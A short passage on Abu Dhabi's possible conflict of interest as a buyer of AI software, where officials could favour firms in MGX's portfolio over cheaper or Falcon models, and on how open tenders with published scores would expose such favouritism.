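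Abu Dhabi does not regulate OpenAI or Anthropic at home, so its conflict of interest arises mainly when it is a customer. Officials choosing software for a government department could favour a company in MGX's portfolio over a cheaper one, or over a Falcon model that would meet the department's needs. Open tenders with published scores would make such favouritism easier to detect.
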